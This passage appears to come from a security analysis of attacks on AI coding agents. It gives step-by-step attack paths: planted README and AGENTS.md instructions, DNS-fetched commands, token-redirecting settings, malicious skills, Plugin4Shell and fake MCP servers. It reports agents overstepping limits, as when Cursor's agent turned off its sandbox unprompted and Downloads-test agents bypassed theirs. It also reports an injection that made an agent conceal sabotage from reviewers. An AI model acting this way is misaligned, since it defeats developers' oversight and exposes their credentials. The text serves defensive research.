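Removing dangerous settings from a project still leaves its text. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, showed how ordinary setup instructions could lead Claude Code to give an attacker control of a developer's machine. They work for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, which pays researchers for reports of flaws and sells a scanner. Their attack went like this:

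1. The repository's instructions tell new users to install some packages and then run an initialisation command.
2. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running.
3. Claude Code installs the packages and tries to use the program, which stops with an error that names the initialisation command.
4. Claude Code runs that command to fix the error.
5. The command starts a setup script, which looks up a text record in the internet's domain name system (DNS) and runs the record's contents as a command.
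6. The attacker controls the record. Its contents open a connection through which the attacker can type commands as the developer.

The final command never appears in the repository, and the attacker can replace it at any time by editing the record, so someone who checks the repository can't know what it will run later.

A reviewer who read the script closely could catch this, although Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no reviewer or scanner would. The script is in the repository, and it fetches text from outside and executes it. A reviewer could object to that line without knowing what the text will be. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration and give no number of trials or success rate, so their result shows that the attack path works but not how often Claude Code would follow it.

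The case also stretches the idea of an indirect prompt injection, because the developer wanted to run the project and the instructions described how to do it. A model trained to ignore instructions that conflict with its user's request would have had no reason to ignore these. A hurried developer following them by hand would have run the same script. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports 0DIN's advice that agents should show what a command will execute, including what its scripts fetch. This is hard to do completely because a script may fetch its next step only after it has started.

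The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that sells no security product, got a similar result with agents asked to check a downloaded project for security problems. According to The Hacker News, the project's introductory README file recommends a checking script, which the agent runs as part of the check. The script then starts the attacker's program. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that this worked in Claude Code's auto mode and in the equivalent mode of Codex. The tests covered three Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5.

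### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Besides a README, which is written mainly for people, a project can contain a file written for agents. This file is usually called `AGENTS.md` and explains how to build and test the code. Codex loads it at startup and treats the contents as working instructions. Claude Code has its own version, `CLAUDE.md`. Since September 2026 it also reads `AGENTS.md` if the folder has no `CLAUDE.md`, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

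In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious `AGENTS.md` on a customer's computer. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, noticed it when its software stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The agent was started in the Downloads folder and was following the `AGENTS.md` there. Forever says it blocked the installation before any code ran, and it reported no theft.

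Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suggests that it came from a web page, since a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but not for a text file. Forever built such a page and showed that this method works, but that doesn't prove the customer's file arrived that way.

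Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder that the user trusts. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it an unrelated task, it changed its own settings, then installed the package named in the planted `AGENTS.md`. The file is 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidance, which helps the attack because Codex refuses a short request for the same package.

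For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to save a setting that supposedly points to a company gateway. The setting actually sends Claude Code's requests, which carry the user's login token, to the attacker's server. The researchers replayed a captured token and took over the account. The file is also meant to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which immediately connects to the attacker's server and can receive commands from it.

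| What the agent did | Share of Forever's tests |
|---|---|
| Codex ran the attacker's code | Over 90% |
| Claude Code saved the redirecting setting | About 50% |
| Claude Code ran the attacker's code in the same session | About 20% |

The 90% and 50% figures for the two agents aren't directly comparable because the files and goals differed. For running code, the closer comparison is between 90% and 20%. Most of the Codex tests also used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

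Help Net Security reports these rates without the number of attempts, so their precision is unclear. If the researchers saw 10 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70% (a 95% confidence interval). With 100 successes in 200 attempts, the range would narrow to 43% to 57%. Cornelißen points out that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures.

Codex's default sandbox should have made the attack harder, because the attack needed network access and had to write outside the project folder. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, later said that agents in the Downloads tests had got around their sandbox without asking permission. That would explain the result, but the rate may also depend on how the researchers set up Codex.

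Forever Security says about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on customers' machines. These figures show that the habit is common enough for attackers to exploit, but they don't support Forever's broader claim that everyone who uses a coding agent and a browser is exposed, since a company counts towards the half even if only one employee did this once.

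An attacker can plant the file by other routes. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, a demonstration by the vendor Backslash Security, Waizman (2026) put it in a project and ran Codex in its non-interactive mode. Codex carried out the planted instructions before the user's request. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a malicious software library writes the file after detecting that Codex is running. The file contains instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit this from the summary of the change. The library can already run code, so the attacker gains little additional access, but the agent now writes the sabotage and conceals it from the person who reviews its work.

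### How one change reaches later projects

The `AGENTS.md` attack on Codex combines both mechanisms. The model follows planted text once, and the harness then starts the attacker's program every time.

Codex keeps settings for the whole machine in a file in the user's home directory. According to Clubic, the planted text made Codex add an MCP server to that file. If the developer later opens Codex in a different, clean project, the harness reads the machine-wide settings and starts the server, without the model having to be fooled again. Deleting the `AGENTS.md` doesn't remove the server, because the change is now in a different file.

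The Claude Code variant is more closely tied to the project folder, because the redirecting address is in a settings file that applies when Claude Code starts in that project. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* advises users to look for the address in that file. If an attacker steals a login token, however, they can use it from another computer.

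Utevsky lists the redirecting setting as blocked from project files since January, but Forever's attack used it in October. Either the block was narrower than Utevsky's list suggests, or Claude Code had since begun to accept the setting again.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, studied this kind of spread in 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Besides the role that sets its priority for the model, they give each piece of text in a prompt a scope, which determines where it applies. The scopes, from widest to narrowest, are

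user > project > session.

Text from a web page that the agent reads has session scope, so it disappears when the agent restarts. If the page causes the agent to copy that text into an instruction file in the home directory, the text gains user scope, and the harness loads it in every later project. The text can also gain priority, because the model first received it as tool output, which it should trust least, and now receives it as the user's standing instructions.

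The researchers carried out such attacks on all 12 harnesses and counted 282 vulnerable sources of text. Their academic study measured what the harnesses permit, not how often a model would make the copy. The makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have released versions meant to reduce the problem.

### Local files in built-in browsers

Several coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. A normal browser treats every page as potentially hostile and, among other things, stops a page saved on the computer from reading other files there. Forever Security tested five tools whose makers had loosened such rules and published the results on 29 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, calls the report partly advertising but says its technical details are well documented.

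In three of the tools, opening one local file could expose the rest of the disk. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes a project disguised as a financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up, and the agent offers a link to a page in the project. The developer clicks the link and sees nothing unusual.

VS Code and Claude Desktop limited such a page to its own project folder, but the limit didn't cover web workers (scripts that a page can run in the background), so a worker could read any file. Codex had no folder limit. The page found files worth taking by reading the hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. On Forever's test machine, it collected SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens and sent them out.

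| Tool | What a page could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read the whole disk from one local file | Open; OpenAI had not replied since July |
| VS Code | The same | Open; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Fixed |
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a hidden command after one keypress | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

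Some of these attacks require more from the model than others. In the file-reading attacks, the model only has to offer a link, and the page's own code carries out the rest of the attack. In Cursor, the agent had to read a command hidden behind a button and ask to run it, which didn't happen every time. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

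Noma Security found what appears to be the same weakness in Claude's desktop application, where a page disguised as a test report ran in the preview pane and could send out keys and tokens. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma got around Anthropic's first patch with a web worker, and that version 1.30096.1 fully fixes the flaw. Anthropic rated its severity 8.7 out of 10.

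### Whether workspace trust can be the boundary

Anthropic responded to TrustFall that a user who accepts the trust dialog consents to everything in the project's configuration, so whatever runs afterwards has the user's permission. Microsoft and Anthropic gave the same reason for declining Forever's browser reports.

This position has some merit, because developers have always run other people's build scripts, and a malicious project could harm them before coding agents existed.

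Weizman replies that users can't use an agent in a folder they don't trust, so everyone accepts the prompt. He told Help Net Security that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That overstates it, because a prompt that lists the servers, as Gemini CLI's does, gives a careful user a basis for refusing. But users do have to trust an unfamiliar project before the agent can help them judge it. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes and objects only that the dialog doesn't show users what they are agreeing to.

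A stronger objection is that users approve a folder once, but its contents keep changing. A web page can add a file to a trusted Downloads folder, and a colleague's update can replace an approved command. A user who approved the folder last month did not consent to these changes, even if the dialog listed everything in the folder at the time.

Anthropic has not applied its rule consistently either. It declined the report on Claude Desktop that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted the one Noma filed a day later. Its fix for the build action fits the rule better, because nobody had consented in that case.

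Users who don't want to rely on the dialog can overrule the project through Claude Code's managed settings, which an administrator installs on the machine and no project file can override. These settings can turn off automatic approval of project servers everywhere. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, has rarely seen a company configure them securely.

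## Skills, plug-ins and MCP servers from public registries

Settings shipped inside a project arrive with code the developer wanted for other reasons, but developers also extend their agents deliberately by installing skills, MCP servers and plug-ins published by strangers. Installing a single plug-in can add a skill, the scripts it calls and an MCP server that the scripts use. Red Hat (2026) points out that the user agrees to the installation as a whole, not to each part separately.

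Public registries list such packages much as app stores list apps. But the major community registries for skills require no security review before publication, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### How a skill loads in stages

A skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. Any scripts and reference files are in the same folder. An agent with hundreds of skills can't fit all of this into its prompt, so it loads only the parts of each skill that the task requires.

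Suppose a developer has installed a skill for extracting text from PDF files. When a session starts, the harness puts only the skill's name, location and description in the prompt. If the developer asks about a PDF, the model may match the request to the description and load the full instructions. These direct the agent to a script in the skill's folder, and the harness runs it.

| Stage | When it loads | What it gives the skill's author |
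|---|---|---|
| Description | At the start of every session | A few lines in the prompt, which can influence whether the model picks the skill |
| Instructions | When the model picks the skill | Directions that the model tends to follow, using any tool the agent has |
| Scripts and other files | When the instructions call for them | In Claude Code, the user's own access to files, credentials and the network |

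A skill's author can do harm before any script runs. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) cites attacks that use only the skill's name and description. The skill's instructions are more powerful, because they can direct the agent to read a file or run a command with its ordinary tools. Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in material that should contain only data. They work poorly on a skill, which consists of instructions, because a malicious line looks like the legitimate ones around it.

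A script's access depends on the harness. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full rights in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the optional sandbox. A skill can list the permissions it needs, but the standard doesn't require a harness to enforce them, so users can't rely on the list to know what a skill will do.

In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated the risk with a skill that supposedly made GIF images but downloaded and ran real ransomware. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

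### Malicious, careless and honest skills

A malicious skill is written to harm its user. In one real case, a calculator skill's script connected to an attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

A carelessly written skill works as described but exposes a secret. Its author might leave a password in the published code, which puts the author's own account at risk, or the script might endanger the user by printing their API key while it runs.

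A skill written in good faith can also carry an attack if it fetches text from elsewhere. For example, a skill for building web pages might send the agent to a design tool's online documentation. If an attacker gains control of that page, it can become a poisoned input even though nothing in the skill's folder has changed.

A registry can remove a malicious skill, and an author can fix a careless one. A skill that fetches a poisoned page has nothing in it to fix, so protection has to come from limiting what the skill fetches or what the agent may do afterwards.

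### Risky patterns and confirmed attacks

Studies of public skills report very different rates because some count anything risky and others count only confirmed attacks.

In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, for *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). They analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use. Their scanner combined fixed rules with a language model to look for 14 patterns, and found at least one in 8,126 skills (26.1%). The most common groups of patterns were ways to send data out (13.3%) and ways to gain extra privileges (11.8%). The odds of finding a pattern were 2.12 times as high in skills with scripts as in skills with only instructions.

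The study calls all of these vulnerabilities, but the term covers deliberate attacks, careless code and practices that could cause harm. A skill counts if it installs a software package without specifying an exact version, as many legitimate programs do. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern that the researchers considered a strong sign of malice. In a hand-checked sample, about 13% of the cases the scanner flagged were false alarms. At that rate, roughly 1,080 of the 8,126 flagged across the whole collection would be false alarms.

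Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only skills that behaved maliciously and appeared to do so on purpose. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down as follows:

1. Rules and a language model searched the text and scripts for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake API and SSH keys, and recorded the files it opened and the connections it made. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious.
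3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills make up about 0.16% of the collection. Fewer than 4% of the skills flagged in the first step turned out to be malicious, so a suspicious pattern alone is weak evidence. The registries removed all of the malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

The true number was probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds. They could have missed a skill that waited longer, or one whose author planned to add the harmful part later.

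Etteib and colleagues searched for attacks written mainly as instructions. Their detector uses a small language model to find the passages in a skill that attract the most attention as instructions, and a larger model then judges only those passages. This takes much less computation than having the larger model read everything, so they could scan about 134,000 skills from the registries Lobehub, Skills.sh and ClawHub. They reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and most of those got past two existing scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector.

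The paper gives the detector's precision in this scan as 83%, but the 131 confirmed cases are only 36% of the 359 flagged. Including the 80 offensive hacking tools, which the researchers counted separately, raises the figure to 59%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 131 confirmed cases, but it leaves unclear how many false alarms a registry would have to handle.

### Skills that leak credentials

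Carelessness exposes more credentials than malice does, at least in the one study that measured both. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake keys, and checked the results by hand.

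The study found that 520 of the sampled skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. In 437 of them, the developers had been careless, and the other 83 were malicious. Because the sample was random, the result suggests that about 5,200 skills in the whole registry leaked credentials.

The most common cause was debug logging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) that the study classes as vulnerabilities. Programmers often print values to the screen to check that a program works. In an ordinary program, a printed key appears only in the developer's own terminal, but in a coding agent it also enters the prompt, so the model can repeat it. If the agent reads a poisoned ticket later in the session, instructions in the ticket could make it reveal the key without opening a credential file.

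Another cause was credentials written directly into the code, which the researchers found in 107 skills. About 72% of these cases showed signs that an AI tool had helped write the code. This doesn't prove that the tools caused the mistake, because the study gives no rate for similar skills written without them.

In 76.3% of cases, the researchers had to read the instructions and the code together to find the leak. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a script that prints everything it receives. Neither part looks wrong alone, so a tool that scans only code would miss the leak.

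In sandbox tests, 466 of the 520 skills were exploitable, most of them during ordinary use and without special privileges. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the code. But people copy skills into their own repositories, and more than 50 independent copies still contained secrets that the original authors had removed, so the owner has to revoke the key, as with MCP configuration files.

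### Why ClawHub's rate was so much higher

In March 2026, Cisco reported over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *SKILLLITE* that these made up roughly 20% of the registry and that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, planted them all. Trent (2026) says in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the skills directed agents to download a program that stole browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

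The 20% is about 125 times the 0.16% from January. The size of the registries explains most of the gap. If 800 skills made up 20% of ClawHub, it held about 4,000, while the January study covered 98,380. The difference splits into two parts:

(98,380 ÷ 4,000) × (800 ÷ 157) ≈ 25 × 5 = 125.

The same 800 skills would have made up less than 1% of the January collection. The malicious share also varies by registry, even when the method and date are identical. Based on figures from Liu, Chen and colleagues, it was 0.08% on skills.rest and 0.19% on SkillsMP.

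Differences in date and definition help explain the remaining factor of five. The January collection predates a large campaign, apparently ClawHavoc, that Li and colleagues date to February. They attribute at least 1,184 skills to it, so even the count for one campaign depends on the date and method of counting. The January researchers also ran and reviewed every skill they counted, while Cisco's figure covers skills linked to a single campaign.

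Such campaigns can change any study's result. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills in the January study. Without that attacker, the rate would have been about 0.07%.

The main results compare as follows:

| Source | Registry and date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | Skills with at least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
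| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same registries, January 2026 | Skills that behaved maliciously when run | 0.16% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | Skills that leaked credentials, mostly through carelessness | 3.1% |
| Cisco, cited by Ou and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Skills planted by one campaign | About 20% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Lobehub, Skills.sh and ClawHub, 2026 | Malicious skills found mainly through their instructions | About 0.1% |

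A falling percentage of malicious skills can also obscure a rise in their number. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the antivirus maker ESET had scanned about 60,000 skills by March 2026 and almost 900,000 by May. The number of malicious skills it found rose from about 600 to over 3,000, while their share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

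The chance that a developer installs a malicious skill depends on which skills people choose, and attackers work hard to get theirs chosen, so none of these percentages measures that chance.

### Skills that change after the review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR built a skill to test whether scanners would notice a change outside the package. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that it passed the scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. A German blog post, *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, describes the steps:

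1. AIR published a skill that promised to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill sent the agent to a setup page on a domain that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.
2. At first, the link led to the real Stitch documentation.
3. AIR asked the maintainers of a popular skill collection on GitHub to include the skill. They agreed after a few days, and the skill benefited from the collection's reputation. AIR also bought an advertisement on Instagram.
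4. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page could have told agents to download and run a script, but it only collected the user's email address.

AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this, and AIR sells protection against such attacks. But in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found the proposal, the review and the skill file on GitHub, which independently supports parts of AIR's account. Trail of Bits had demonstrated the same gap in scanners three weeks earlier.

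TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, the registry of the cloud company Vercel. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and database passwords and send them out.

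One family of these skills was installed 1.7 million times. This isn't the number of victims, because one person can install a skill many times, and some installations may have come before the harmful update. Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people lost credentials.

### Plugin4Shell: a version lock that nobody checked

Marketplaces try to prevent such changes by pinning a plug-in to one reviewed version. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. If the marketplace lists the reviewed version's hash, the agent should install that code even if the author later publishes something else.

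In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but didn't check which version they received. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell and built working attacks against all four agents. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how the attack works in the first three:

1. The attacker publishes a useful plug-in or takes over the repository of an existing one.
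2. The marketplace reviews a version and pins its hash.
3. The attacker creates a branch, which is a named line of development in Git, and uses the pinned hash as its name. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
4. The agent asks Git for the hash. The request now matches both the reviewed version and the branch, and Git chooses the branch.
5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

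Gemini CLI downloads the correct version, but a branch with a different special name can replace it in the next step. One line of code fixes both forms by comparing the installed version with the pinned one and stopping if they differ.

Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so the attack can reach users without any action on their part. When the marketplace pins a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step, and the attacker's code can replace a plug-in that the user installed months ago. The model is not involved, just as it is not involved when project settings start programs.

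For the first three agents, the attack needs a repository on a service that allows branch names that look like a hash, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. AIR notes that GitHub doesn't allow them, so for these agents its claim that everyone who installs plug-ins from a marketplace with a major coding agent is exposed is too broad. AIR also found 925 skills in use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, which supports its claim that attackers can get control of a trusted repository. But its only evidence for Plugin4Shell is its own test attacks, and the accounts report no victims.

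Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that, as of September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI, which it was retiring, and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site blocks the misleading branch names. AIR's researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories from other sites, where this protection doesn't apply.

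### MCP servers that attack when they start

Like a server defined in a project's settings, an MCP server that a developer installs can run malicious code as soon as it starts. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported such a campaign, which the security vendor Apiiro had found. Two servers on GitHub posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. They offered to check a trader's volume and points, and the attack went as follows:

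1. A developer finds the server on GitHub, downloads it and adds it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.
2. The harness starts the server with the user's permissions.
3. The server's code immediately begins a hidden task that downloads and runs malware for Windows. In Apiiro's test, the download began about 18 seconds after the first start.
4. One part of the malware steals data. Another watches the clipboard and replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers' addresses.

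Asking the user to approve each tool call would come too late, because the malware is already running when the first prompt appears. The user's decisive mistake was choosing the server, and the attackers had prepared for that choice. Their repositories came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to be fake.

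Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments to the addresses in the malware. Victims' losses may differ from this amount. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

Early in 2026, the security vendor Straiker found a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring. The copy installed a program that steals data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers had submitted the copy to legitimate registries and that MCP Market still listed it.

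A fake server can also steal data while doing its job. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes a copy of the server for the email service Postmark, published on npm under the same name. The attacker had added one line of code that sent them a hidden copy of each email. Having the user approve each email would not have stopped this, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's request.

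### What scanning and version pinning can catch

Scanners that use fixed rules are fast, but they can't check whether a suspicious action belongs to the task. Ou and colleagues give the example of network access, which makes sense in a skill that deploys software but not in one that processes documents. Newer scanners use a language model to compare what a skill does with its purpose. Ou and colleagues' own scanner of this kind had F1 scores of 0.966 and 0.905 on two collections of test skills, but 0.807 on confirmed malicious skills from real registries. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

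Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to the rate in the January study. A scanner that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 144 malicious skills and 4,992 harmless ones. The share of correct alarms would be

144 ÷ (144 + 4,992) ≈ 2.8%.

A registry then has to review thousands of skills by hand or raise the threshold and miss more attacks. Running the flagged skills in a sandbox, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, removes most of the false alarms but takes more time.

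Pinning works differently, because it doesn't judge whether code is safe. It only ensures that the user gets the version someone chose. The two controls would have performed as follows in the cases above:

| Case | Scan of the package before publication | Pin that the agent verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that contains an attack from the start | Can catch it | Keeps the malicious version in place |
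| Skill that prints the user's key | Can catch it if the scanner reads the instructions and code together | Keeps the faulty version in place |
| Skill on skills.sh that turned malicious later | Finds nothing in the first version | Blocks the change until someone accepts the new version |
| AIR's skill with the replaced web page | Finds nothing | Doesn't cover the page |
| Plug-in replaced through Plugin4Shell | Checks the reviewed code, not the replacement | Blocks it |
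| Fake MCP server downloaded from GitHub | Doesn't happen, because no registry is involved | Keeps the malicious version in place |

Verified pins are therefore worth having for plug-ins that update themselves, as long as someone reviews each new version before moving the pin to it. Red Hat explains that without a pin, every new installation gets whatever is in the repository's default branch at that moment, so a single malicious change affects everyone who installs the plug-in afterwards.

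Neither scanning nor pinning covers text that a skill fetches while it runs. If the author puts the text in the package instead, both controls apply to it, but it will go out of date. For documentation that changes every week, users may prefer the live page and accept the risk.

Digital Applied reports that ClawHub now rescans its skills every day, checks publishers' identities and bans deliberately unreadable code. Daily scans could catch an update like those on skills.sh, though agents that install it before the next scan would still be affected. The scans wouldn't catch AIR's replaced page unless the scanner also followed the link.

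Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from the machines where people have installed it. After Zenity Labs reported the skills.sh campaign, Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their own copies. Anyone whose agent had run the malicious version would also have to replace every credential the agent could read.

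## Three breaches: Nx, Cline and Cursor

Between August 2025 and October 2026, attackers put unauthorised software on other people's machines through three popular developer tools: Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects, and the coding agents Cline and Cursor. Each attacker first stole a credential that let them publish under a name developers trusted. Each breach involved coding agents in a different way.

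### Nx: the agent as a search tool

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm, where they stayed for several hours. According to Nx's maintainers, the attacker got the publishing token through the project's automated build jobs on GitHub:

1. On 21 August, the maintainers added a job that checked the title of each pull request. The job pasted the title into a shell command, so a stranger could put a command in a title and the build server would run it.
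2. The maintainers soon removed the job from the main branch, but a copy remained on an older one. The attacker opened a pull request against that older branch.
3. The job had write access to the repository. The attacker used it to start the release job and make that job send out Nx's npm token.
4. The attacker published the malicious versions with the token.

No language model took part in any of this. The shell ran a stranger's text because a script had mixed it with a command.

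The attack then used coding agents on the victims' machines. When someone installed a malicious version on macOS or Linux, a script looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list the paths of files that might hold cryptocurrency wallets, keys or other secrets. The script then read those files itself.

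The rest of the attack used ordinary code, which got the user's login token from GitHub's command-line tool, copied npm's login file and collected the environment variables. The code then uploaded everything to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. It also reported that 33% of the affected systems had at least one AI client installed, which the agent step needed to work. Some agents refused the request, and an agent that isn't signed in can't answer, so the step must have worked on fewer than a third of the systems.

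GitGuardian's total doesn't separate the secrets that agents found from those the script copied directly. But GitHub tokens were the largest group, and the script could get those without an agent, so ordinary code probably took most of the important secrets. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, also without an agent. The security firm Wiz counted thousands of these repositories.

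The agent saved the attacker some programming, because an agent can work out from a folder's contents where the owner might keep a wallet. A script with a long list of places to search would have achieved much the same.

The request came from a program running under the user's account, through the same channel the user would have used, so this also wasn't an indirect prompt injection. Training a model to distrust web pages and tickets would have given it no reason to distrust this request. An agent could refuse only because the request itself looked harmful, as some did.

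### Cline: from an issue to a release token

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up Claude Code on GitHub to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue. The issue's title went into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger to Cline on 1 January 2026. After getting no useful reply, he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job the same day. On 17 February, someone used a valid npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

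The sorting job had no npm token to steal. Khan described how an attacker could nevertheless get from an issue to the token:

1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions for the agent in its title.
2. The agent follows them and installs the attacker's package, which runs code on the build server.
3. That code fills the repository's build cache until GitHub deletes the older entries. The cache is a store of downloaded components that saves each job from fetching them again.
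4. The code puts altered components in the cache under the names that the nightly release job expects.
5. The release job loads the altered components and runs them. Its environment contains the npm token, which the attacker's code sends out.

The evidence for the links in this path is uneven:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue reached an agent that could run commands | Proved by the job's settings, which were public |
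| Text in an issue could make the agent run a command | Demonstrated by Khan on a copy of the repository |
| The sorting job could alter what the release job loaded | Follows from the cache that the two jobs shared |
| Someone used this path to steal Cline's token | Inferred |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a valid token | Confirmed by Cline |

The inference is strong. Khan says that another person found his test material and used it against Cline, and the theft of a publishing token is what his attack path would produce. But the unauthorised version shows only that someone had the token, not how they got it, since a token can also leak from a maintainer's laptop or an old log.

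Cline could have stopped the publication even after the theft. It revoked credentials when Khan published his findings, but by its own account it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The attacker used that token eight days later.

The harm was small for a breach of this kind. Version 2.3.0 added a step that installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate agent, on the user's machine. That version was available for about eight hours and had around 4,000 downloads, some of which will have come from automated systems. The same step could have installed a program that stole every credential on the machine.

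Giving an agent's build job no secrets of its own is a sensible precaution, but it wasn't enough here, because the job shared a cache with another job that did have them. Nobody was watching either. A developer at a laptop might wonder why an agent that is sorting issues wants to install a package, whereas a build server just carries out the request. (The later flaw in Claude Code's build action, CVE-2026-47751, didn't need the agent's cooperation, because a settings file started the attacker's program.)

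### Cursor: from a supplier's key to a marketplace

The attacker who breached Cursor in October 2026 didn't have to deceive a model at any point. The path began at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, gives the following sequence:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that it used for sharing data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied data from the bucket.
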